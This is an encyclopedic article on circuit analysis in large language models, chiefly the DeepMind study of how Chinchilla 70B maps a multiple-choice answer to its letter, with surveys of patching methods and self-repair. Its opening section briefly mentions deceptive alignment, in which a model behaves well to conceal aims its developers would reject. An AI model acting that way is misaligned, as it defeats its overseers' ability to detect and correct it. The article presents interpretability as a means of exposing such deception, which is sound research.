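# Circuit analyses carried out directly on language models with tens of billions of parameters

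## What a circuit analysis is and why model size matters

A circuit analysis of a language model is an attempt to find the internal parts that produce one particular behaviour, such as picking the right letter in a multiple-choice question, and work out how they interact. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained neural network. Most of the early analyses used small models. Since 2023, several groups have worked directly on models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, and the usual measure of a model's size) and on Claude, a family of commercial models from the AI company Anthropic.

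Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model built by DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. They pointed out that developers train and evaluate large models by their outward behaviour alone. Understanding a model's internal reasoning could strengthen oversight and might expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal aims its developers would reject.

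### Inside a transformer

Chinchilla, Claude and nearly all other current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

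A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within each position.

An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position it writes to, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector at each of these positions, averages the value vectors according to the shares, transforms the average with an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys (the QK part) therefore determine where the head reads from, and values and outputs (the OV part) determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two parts separately. For example, in the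 sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the QK part of a head at the final "to" may match its query to the key at "Mary", and the OV part may write the name "Mary" into the stream at "to".

An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

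After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the components wrote, the logits are also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. If a component wrote the vector *f*, the unembedding matrix is *W* and the rescaling divides by *r*, the component contributes *W f / r* directly to the logits. For a given *r*, a researcher can calculate this contribution for every head and every MLP after a single run of the model.

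### Circuits

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for one task. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI, completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary".

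Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out most of this task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second set uses that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third set copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit includes 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a token position. The researchers tested whether it does the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), includes every part the model uses for the task (completeness), and leaves out irrelevant parts (minimality). Although this is the standard small-model example, it is still a partial explanation. The circuit did well on average but failed the hardest versions of the tests. It also leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when the researchers disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

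### Activation patching

Researchers cannot establish that a component matters just by looking at its activations, the numbers it outputs on a given input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that researchers can often decode information from a model's internals that the model never uses. Circuit analysis therefore depends on interventions, most commonly activation patching.

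*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation of one component, such as an MLP, with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry that information.

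The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Replacing the English sentence with its Italian translation locates the parts that handle language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. The experiment will miss any component that behaves the same on both prompts, even if it is essential to the answer.

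The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a variant of it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, so the first test misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the second test finds both. If A or B alone is enough, the first test finds both and the second misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this asymmetry underrated, and it explains how two careful studies of the same behaviour can report different components. Prompt-based studies also test components only on the kind of prompt they use, and a component may do something else entirely on other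 text.

### Direct and total effect

A component can influence the output directly or through later components that respond to it. Lieberum and colleagues illustrate this with three nodes, where A affects B both directly and through C. As an example with invented numbers, suppose C = 2A and B = A + 3C. When A is 1, C is 2 and B is 7. If A changes to 2 and C responds, C becomes 4 and B becomes 14, so the total effect is 7. If only the connection from A to B receives the new value and C stays at 2, B becomes 8, so the direct effect is 1. The remaining 6 is the indirect effect through C.

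In a transformer, ordinary activation patching measures a component's total effect, because the patched value reaches all later components. To isolate a direct effect, researchers change only what one component passes to another and hold the other routes fixed, a technique that Wang and colleagues named path patching. The two effects can differ greatly. If B = A + C and C = −A, for example, changing A has a direct effect on B but no total effect, because C cancels the change.

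Something similar happens in real models. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do not normally copy the name to the output but start to when the researchers disable the usual heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such compensation replaced about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed. Under patching, a head that adds 1.0 to a logit would then appear to add only 0.3, because other components make up the difference.

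### Features and superposition

The choice of parts matters as much as the choice of intervention. A head or a neuron is a natural unit for an engineer, but it may not correspond to one concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are directions in a model's activations, or units learned from those activations, that represent a recognisable concept. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction encoded gender and another royalty.

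In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated why features and neurons don't line up. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. This way of storing more features than there are dimensions or neurons is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues said they were unsure how much of this toy result carries over to real networks.

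If language models store concepts this way, a circuit drawn in whole heads and MLPs will have nodes that each do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, gives this reason for building circuits out of learned features instead. Its method trains an additional network, a transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at any time.

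### Why size was a worry

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), while Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 (80 layers of 64). In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed networks with at most two layers and no MLPs, and wrote that fully reverse engineering realistic models remained a very long way off. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists scalability among the standing concerns about the field. Unless small and large models share features and circuits, findings will not transfer between them and researchers must analyze each model separately.

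Some behaviours can't be studied in small models because small models lack them. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla cannot match a correct answer to its letter in a multiple-choice question, so finding out how a Chinchilla model does this requires analysing the 70B version. Such an analysis can run into three kinds of problem, and a study that avoids one may still have another.

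**The tools may not run at this scale.** Patching one component at one position takes one run of the model. For a 100-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 15,600 combinations of position and component, counting each MLP as one component. Chinchilla has 520,000, and each run involves about 600 times as many parameters. Some methods avoid the full sweep. The formula for logit contributions covers every component in one run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches of the whole residual stream, and they mention fast approximations for large models. Software is another obstacle. The DeepMind group first wrote its code for small models and then had to redesign it extensively for Chinchilla. Guidance on methods also lagged, since the experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used models with at most 6 billion parameters.

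**The human labour may become too great.** A computer can rank components by effect, but in these early studies people had to work out what each one did. Wang and colleagues examined where each class of head attends and designed separate experiments to test its suspected role. Lieberum and colleagues said that identifying and classifying circuit parts by hand was very labour intensive, and urged others to automate it. The labour depends on how many parts matter to a behaviour, and it need not grow in proportion to the model, since a large model could solve a task with a few dozen heads, as GPT-2 small does.

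Even if a sweep of a large model finishes on time, it may identify a set of components whose behaviour nobody can describe. Depth is one reason. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the residual stream has 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it. These neurons have to communicate through the residual stream in superposition. Larger models also have more room for backup behaviour, though size cannot be the whole cause because GPT-2 small already shows it. Lieberum and colleagues got their tools to work on Chinchilla but still judged the results noisy and at times contradictory.

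### The studies and the models they used

Researchers have used several methods to study large models. Lieberum and colleagues analysed only whole attention heads and MLPs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that tests whether a location in the model holds a specific variable of a proposed algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, and a companion paper from Anthropic applies them to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs on Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The first row of the table shows GPT-2 small for scale.

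| Study | Date | Model | Parameters | Method | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | November 2022 | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Path patching | Attention heads |
| Lieberum and colleagues | July 2023 | Chinchilla 70B | 70 billion | Logit contributions, activation patching, attention patterns | Attention heads and whole MLPs |
| Ameisen and colleagues, with companion paper | March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Attribution graphs | Learned features |
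| Prakash and colleagues | May 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 14, 70 and 405 billion | Interchange interventions | Residual-stream vectors and subspaces of them |
| Hanna and Ameisen | April 2026 | Qwen-3, five sizes | 0.6 to 14 billion | Attribution graphs | Learned features |

Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 study is at the lower end of what counts as large. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3, but only on its behaviour, because the transcoders they used did not cover models above 14 billion parameters. They still describe their work as the largest feature-circuit study on open models so far.

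Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for its Claude models, so nobody outside the company can compare their size with that of Chinchilla or Llama. Anthropic uses the name Haiku for its smaller, faster models. The Claude studies count as large-model studies because they analyze production systems, and Ameisen and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Haiku a frontier model. Because Claude's size is unpublished, comparing the Claude results with those for the 405-billion-parameter Llama cannot isolate the effect of size.

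## Finding the answer-selection circuit in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the methods that worked on GPT-2 small also work on Chinchilla 70B. They needed a behaviour simple enough to analyse but found only in the large model. They chose the last step of answering a multiple-choice question, in which the model outputs the letter beside the answer it has already computed.

### The task

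The questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. To answer one, the model has to be able to identify the right option and to connect that option to its label (A, B, C or D). The study covers only the second ability.

The researchers compared three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, giving each model five solved examples before every question (the 5-shot format). They scored the models on the letter of the answer and, separately, on its text. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

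| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did somewhat better than chance by text but no better than chance by letter, which suggests that it had some of the knowledge but could not link it to a letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge. Each asks which option corresponds to a given word fragment, such as "concent", that appears among the options. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had the same average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) as assigning equal probability to the four letters, which means they had learned that the reply should be A, B, C or D but not how to choose the correct one.

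Chinchilla 70B was a good test of whether the tools work at scale, but answering multiple-choice questions does not require a model of that size. In a footnote, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that such questions are probably rare in Chinchilla's training data and that the task may not be hard for a neural network to learn. Later work on open models supports them. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and many scored at or near 100%. It also tested saved versions of Olmo 7B from different points in training, and accuracy on these questions rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000. A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, reports that Llama 3.2 3B scored above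 90% on questions very like the "concent" ones.

For the circuit analysis, the researchers dropped the solved examples and used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. Each prompt opens with a sentence about a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic. The question and four labelled options follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (". The open bracket makes a bare letter the natural next token, so the model doesn't spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens for the same letter.

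### Scoring every component at once

The search started with the components that act on the logits directly. Lieberum and colleagues treated every attention head and every MLP as a node in the circuit. They calculated each node's direct effect on the logits at the final token as Δ = *W f / r*, where *f* is the vector that the node writes, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and *r* is a rescaling factor. In Chinchilla, *r* is the root mean square of the final residual-stream vector. They recorded *r* for each prompt and treated it as fixed, so a single run gave them the direct effects of all 5,200 nodes (5,120 heads and 80 MLPs).

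A raw contribution to the logit of the correct letter can mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A node that adds 2 to every logit changes nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted the node's average effect on the four letters from its effect on the correct one. If C is the correct answer, this gives

net effect = Δ(C) − [Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + Δ(D)] / 4

In an invented example, a head that adds 2.0 to C and 0.4 to each of the other letters has a mean effect of 0.8 and a net effect of 1.2. A head that adds 2.0 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, even though it makes them much more likely relative to other words.

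Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would also have been legitimate, but it would have produced a different list of nodes. The list would include nodes that push down unrelated words while treating the four letters alike. Subtracting the mean over only the four letters excludes these nodes, and so misses the part of the circuit that detects that the reply should be a letter. Lieberum and colleagues found several such nodes while exploring. They used the four-letter version because they wanted to know how the model chooses between the options, and they say that a full investigation would need both.

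On average over 128 prompts, a few nodes had moderately large direct effects and many had small ones. The top 45 nodes (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs), fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This sum excludes nodes that consistently lower the correct letter's logit.

Most of the 13 MLPs strongly raised the logits of one or two particular letters when those letters were correct, and had little effect on the logits of the others or even lowered them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simpler pattern in Olmo 7B Instruct, where the MLPs raised the logits of all four letters together and only the attention heads separated the correct letter from the rest.

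### Patching the 45 nodes

Because later components can cancel a node's direct effect, the researchers also patched each of the 45 nodes. They paired questions with different correct answers, such as A and C. They ran the model on the A question, replaced one node's output with its output on the C question, and measured how much the logit of C rose relative to those of the other letters. In activation patching, the C question is called the clean prompt and the A question the corrupted one, though both are ordinary questions.

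The researchers then patched all 45 nodes together and compared the result with the model's normal performance on the C question. They also marked that normal run against the answer to the A question, to get the score expected when a model's answers are unrelated to the question. With the nodes patched, Chinchilla recovered most of its normal loss and accuracy. The 45 outputs together therefore carry enough information to determine which letter the model chooses, at least on the six topics the researchers had used to identify the nodes.

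### Why this finds a cross-section

The joint patch cannot show where the 45 nodes got their information. A node's clean output already reflects the earlier processing, so the earlier nodes don't need patching. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and has only two relevant components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize".

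Suppose the corrupted prompt consists of random words. Patching in the clean neuron restores "Prize" because the neuron's value reflects both "Nobel" and "Peace". Patching in the clean head does not, because the neuron activates only when both words are present and "Peace" is still missing. Clean-to-corrupted patching therefore finds the neuron but misses the head, which only patching from corrupted to clean would reveal.

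Lieberum and colleagues say that their method finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of nodes that separates everything before it from everything after it. If all the information about the answer passes through a set of nodes, patching that set restores the answer, whether the set is near the input or the output. The 45 nodes are near the output because the researchers selected them by direct effect. Finding the rest of the circuit would mean working backwards from these nodes, identifying at each step the earlier nodes that supply the input, and the researchers took one such step.

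### Four kinds of attention head

Before working backwards, the researchers looked at where each of the 32 heads reads from when the model is at the final token. They multiplied the attention a head pays to each position by the length of the value vector there, because a head can attend strongly to a position whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing from it. The resulting patterns fell into four rough groups:

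- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), is one of them.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. They come late in the network, and the researchers suspect that they strengthen information already present at the final position.

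The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, and the paper also has a miscellaneous group. Most single letter heads seem to behave the same way whichever option is correct, but Nanda, a co-author, mentions one that attends to B if B is correct.

A single letter head that reads only the token "B" cannot determine whether option B is correct, because information in a transformer flows only forwards through the text and the option comes after its label. The label D is an exception, since the model has already processed the other three options by then and could work out the answer by elimination. Several single letter heads might still compute something together that none of them can compute alone, an idea known as attention head superposition, but the researchers did not test this. They conclude that a good benchmark score can come from a mixture of heads that implement a general method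 and heads that do not.

Almost all of the output heads that read from the options attend to the labels rather than the option text, so the model has probably identified the correct option by the time these heads act and uses them to look up its letter. The patterns also rule out a plausible alternative, in which the model copies each letter forward onto the text of its option, then finds the correct text at the end and reads the letter from it, because the output heads would then attend to the option text.

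A head could also find the correct option on its own, because the labels B, C and D can hold information about the options before them. Lieberum and colleagues describe a rule in which the head ignores any label after the correct answer and otherwise attends more to a label the more wrong answers precede it. If C is correct, A has no wrong answers before it, B has one and C has two, while D is ignored because it comes after the correct answer. C therefore gets the most attention. The researchers think that L30 H45 may do something like this.

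### From the text of the answer to its letter

One prompt in the study asks when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. Option C is when "a socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology". The paper reports average behaviour over many prompts. If those averages hold for this prompt, the model finds the letter C as follows.

As the model reads the options, MLPs at each label build up a signal for its letter. At the final token, L24 H18 attends to "ideology", the last word of the correct option, C, and copies information from it to the final position. This information enters the query of L40 H62, which matches the key at the label C. L40 H62 therefore attends to that label, and its OV part turns the letter signal into a higher logit for C. Amplification heads then probably boost the result.

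L24 H18 first stood out in the patching experiment, where it had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, as expected of a head that works by influencing other heads. To test this, the researchers used path patching. They changed only what each node's output at the final token contributes to the queries of the correct letter heads, and measured how strongly those heads then attended to the correct label. L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

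Five other heads had strong effects. Two of them, L19 H51 and L26 H20, attend to the end of the correct option's text, as L24 H18 does. The researchers call these three content gatherers. They sometimes split their attention between the ends of two options, which may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. The remaining three, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens and resemble amplification heads. The researchers speculate that these heads clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers wrote.

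Content gatherers explain which label a correct letter head attends to, but the head also needs information at that label that determines which logit to raise. To trace this information, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the head's OV matrix by the unembedding matrix, which gives the logits the head would add if it attended only to one label. They applied this product to the residual stream at successive layers and found that the signal for the letter's identity grew steadily with depth. They also applied it to individual nodes and found that almost all of the signal came from a large, diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, which they call symbol-binding MLPs. The first attention layer may also contribute.

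These MLPs write the same thing whether or not their label is the correct one. The choice between letters therefore comes from the attention of the correct letter heads, and the MLPs only ensure that each head outputs the letter it attends to. Ordinary patching between two questions would be unlikely to detect these MLPs because the label C, for example, produces much the same signal in both prompts, so swapping one for the other changes little. The MLPs' contributions also differ between correct letter heads, so the heads do not all read the letter from exactly the same directions in the residual stream.

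### Where the measurements disagree

The direct and total effects of the 45 nodes matched only loosely. L24 H18 was an expected exception, but three other results were harder to explain.

The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Later parts of the model may calibrate its confidence by weakening logits that are too strong. Alternatively, mixing activations from two different prompts may have unintended effects, or treating *r* as fixed may distort the direct effects. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

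Total effects also varied widely between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some questions. Almost all 45 nodes had a negative total effect when B was the correct answer, meaning that patching in a node from a question whose answer is B made the model less likely to answer B. The researchers do not know why, but they suspect that backup behaviour like that in GPT-2 small distorts measurements made one node at a time.

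The list of 45 nodes may include some that matter little to the answer because later nodes cancel their large direct effects. Lieberum and colleagues could have dropped nodes with a low total effect, but they decided not to because the total effects were so erratic.

A second DeepMind paper from the same month, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), shows how common this kind of disagreement is. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top choice, and the drop in that token's logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer also changes the input to later layers and so should lower the logit by at least as much.

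Researchers found two ways the network compensated when they replaced one attention layer. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the leading token, also pushed it down less when the attention layer supporting that token was gone. Up to about the middle of the network, the attention layers did more of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

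The behaviour of the late MLPs fits the idea that Chinchilla 70B weakens overly strong logits, but the evidence is indirect. McGrath and colleagues examined whole layers, on factual recall, in a model of the size that cannot match answers to letters. They also removed support for a token, whereas the multiple-choice experiments added support for a new letter. MLPs that lower the logit of whichever token is leading could also weaken an added signal. Backup heads respond to a missing signal, so it is less clear that they would do the same. Neither mechanism obviously explains why the problem is worst for B.

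Lieberum and colleagues say that patching one node barely changes the normalisation term *r*, because the final layers contribute most of it, though this may fail when the patched node is in the last few layers. Later measurements on other models suggest a larger effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation step offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. This can happen because removing a head's output may shorten the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. They warn that self-repair is noisy and very difficult to summarise in one figure. The share for Chinchilla 70B is unknown.

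*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that research on self-repair has mostly located compensating components after deleting something from the model, so these experiments show how a network reacts to damage. Lieberum and colleagues worry that their own patches may have the same problem, since any compensation for a patch would be caused by the experiment and would not show how the unpatched model chooses a letter.

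### The rest of the circuit

The study excluded knowledge retrieval, so it does not explain how Chinchilla recalls facts such as what Marx said about religion. It also treats each MLP as a single node, which hides how many neurons are active and what each one does. Lieberum and colleagues recommend that future work use neurons, or groups of neurons, as the basic unit.

The paper's diagram traces the proposed circuit from the content gatherers and symbol-binding MLPs through the correct letter heads to the output. Dashed lines mark connections that the researchers hypothesise but have not shown. For instance, they infer the amplification heads' boost from the heads' late position and attention patterns. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the "concent" questions, they found largely the same nodes, so the end of the circuit is probably not specific to the six MMLU topics. They did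 not examine what these nodes do on ordinary text.

Almost everything upstream of the content gatherers is unexplored. Information about an option has to collect at its last token before L24 H18 can copy it, but the researchers do not say how this happens. They also do not say how the symbol-binding MLPs come to reinforce a label's identity, or whether the same MLPs produce the keys that the correct letter heads match. The largest gap concerns the content gatherers' query, which determines the option they attend to. The researchers speculate that this query is a compressed version of the question, so that the heads only have to find the option that resembles it.

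If that is right, the model makes its choice at the end of the prompt. It could instead evaluate the options as it reads them, in which case L24 H18 only retrieves a decision the model has already made. Studies of other models have found evidence for both views.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B choose an answer. They trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from the residual stream at various points in the prompt. The option's position was readable immediately after the last option, before the model reached "Answer: (", but its letter became readable only later. When they shuffled the letters without moving the options, the early signal still tracked the position, which suggests that these models pick an option first and then find its letter. They argue that studies like the Chinchilla one,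 which intervene mainly at the final token, may miss this earlier step.

The paper's own interventions only partly support the claim. Patching the classifier's directions just after the last option had a negligible effect on the answer, and the effect became strong only at the final open bracket. The early signal may be a by-product that the model never uses, or the model may convert it into another form before using it.

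The forum post on correct-answer features suggests the opposite. It lists the heads with the largest direct effects in three Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and reports several of the types seen in Chinchilla, including heads that attend to the correct label and late heads that attend to the last few tokens. In a second test, the question came after the options, so the models could not know which option was correct while reading them and had to choose later. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and in all three models nearly the same heads were responsible for the answer in both formats.

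This suggests that Llama models don't depend on marking an option as correct while reading it. But the author acknowledges that the comparison covers only heads that act directly on the output. The same final heads could receive their information from different upstream circuits in the two formats, so the test cannot show where the choice takes place. Outside researchers cannot run either experiment on Chinchilla because it is a closed model.

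## What the Chinchilla answer heads represent

A correct letter head attends to the right label, but this does not show how it distinguishes that label from the other three. When the answer is B, the head could be matching the second item in the list, the letter B itself, or some sign that the option is correct, and all three would produce the same attention on an ordinary question. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind spent the second half of their paper trying to separate these possibilities. Earlier circuit studies had mostly traced where information flows in a model. They also wanted to know what the information is, well enough to predict how the heads behave on unfamiliar prompts.

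### Splitting the attention score into four terms

The researchers ran Chinchilla on 1,024 MMLU prompts. For each correct letter head, they collected the keys at the four labels and the query at the final token. They then split every query into the average query, *q*_μ, and the remainder specific to that prompt, *q*_δ. They did the same with the keys, so that *k*_δ is the difference between one label's key and the average key. The score a label receives is the dot product of query and key, which expands into four terms:

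*q · k* = *q*_μ · *k*_μ + *q*_δ · *k*_μ + *q*_μ · *k*_δ + *q*_δ · *k*_δ

- *q*_μ · *k*_μ is the same for every label on every prompt.
- *q*_δ · *k*_μ varies between prompts but adds the same amount to all four labels, so it cannot favour one of them.
- *q*_μ · *k*_δ can differ between labels. It would pick out the answer if the key at the correct label carried a general mark of correctness, because the same average query could then match that mark on any prompt.
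- *q*_δ · *k*_δ depends on both the prompt and the label.

The researchers averaged each term over 256 prompts for each correct letter. In every correct letter head, only *q*_δ · *k*_δ identified the answer. Because the heads attend almost exclusively to labels, the researchers suspect that the average query, *q*_μ, matches any label and so excludes the other tokens.

The query carries the information about which label to choose, as expected if the content gatherers supply it. Because later labels can hold information about earlier options, a head could in principle find the answer from the keys alone, but the correct letter heads don't appear to work that way.

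### Compressing the heads to three dimensions

The researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find out what *q*_δ and *k*_δ contain. Given a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, SVD finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the points all lie near a tilted sheet, for example, two directions describe them almost completely and the rest can be dropped.

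For each head, the researchers pooled the *q*_δ and *k*_δ vectors. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of their variance, the total spread around the average. For the values, which the researchers did not centre first, three directions captured 80–90%. In every head, further directions added much less.

A head that distinguishes four labels and little else should need three dimensions. Each prompt contributes one key for each label, so the four labels' average keys sum to zero after the overall mean is subtracted, and four vectors that sum to zero always fit in three dimensions.

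The remaining variance could still have mattered to the answer, so the researchers tested the compressed heads in two ways. They first recalculated the heads' direct effects using three-dimensional queries, keys and values, and found no substantial difference. They then took the queries and keys from a question with a different answer, computed the resulting attention pattern, and patched it in at the final token. Patching only the correct letter heads restored less of the model's performance than patching all 45 output nodes had, but three-dimensional queries and keys worked as well as the full ones.

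In L40 H62, the keys form four tight clusters, one for each label, arranged as the corners of a tetrahedron. The query points roughly towards the cluster for the correct answer, so when C is correct, it points towards the keys at label C. The queries are much less cleanly separated than the keys. The researchers speculate that the keys stay the same whichever answer is correct, while the scatter in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty. Some other heads are less tidy, and in every head the clusters for at least two letters overlap significantly.

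SVD finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it is more likely to miss an important direction than methods that search directly for one matching a hypothesis. Lieberum and colleagues preferred SVD anyway, because a direct search can overfit and return a match that means little.

### Testing the "Nth item in a list" explanation

The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. In an ordinary MMLU prompt, the second option is always labelled B, so place and letter cannot be told apart. To separate the two, the researchers changed the prompts and repeated the attention patching, using the same three directions they had found on ordinary questions.

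| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons in place of separating line breaks | No significant difference |
| Opening sentence about a knowledgeable AI removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | One third to one half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Almost no contribution from the correct letter heads |

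The first two results show that the heads do not depend on the exact formatting of the question. The original patching experiment also makes it unlikely that the query encodes a position in the text, such as the 110th token. The two questions in each pair generally had different lengths, so their labels were at different positions, yet the patched attention still landed on the right label.

When random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced the labels A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered a third to a half of the loss. The change should have made no difference if the dimensions encoded only an item's place in the list, and they should have recovered very little if they encoded only the letters. The partial recovery suggests that part of the representation is general and part is specific to the usual labels.

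The researchers compared the queries and keys from the changed prompts with the original key clusters in L40 H62. The keys usually pointed in almost the same direction as before, and the queries usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The main difference was in length, as the queries and keys lay closer to their averages with unfamiliar labels.

Shorter query and key vectors make a head favour the right item less strongly, because attention depends on the size of the dot products. In an invented example where the keys form a perfectly regular tetrahedron, suppose the query's dot product is 6 with the matching key and therefore −2 with each of the other three. Softmax then gives the correct label 99.9% of the attention shared among the four. If the query and the keys shrink to half their length but keep their directions, the dot products fall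 to 1.5 and −0.5, and the correct label's share drops to 71%.

Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of strength. Part of the representation may be specific to the letters used. Or Chinchilla's training data may have contained many lists labelled A, B, C, D and few labelled X, P, B, G, so that its representation of list position works better with the familiar labels. The two explanations are hard to separate with this experiment, since a single list feature that weakens on odd labels and a mixture of two features could both produce shorter vectors pointing the same way.

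The result for numbers is weaker evidence. Chinchilla did badly on numbered options even without any patching, so there was little performance for the heads to account for. Besides changing the labels, the researchers had to replace the brackets with colons because of how Chinchilla tokenizes text, reword the end of the prompt, and count several forms of each answer, including the number written as a word. They report anecdotally that the values at the number labels seemed intact but the heads barely attended to those labels, which suggests a failure in the QK part.

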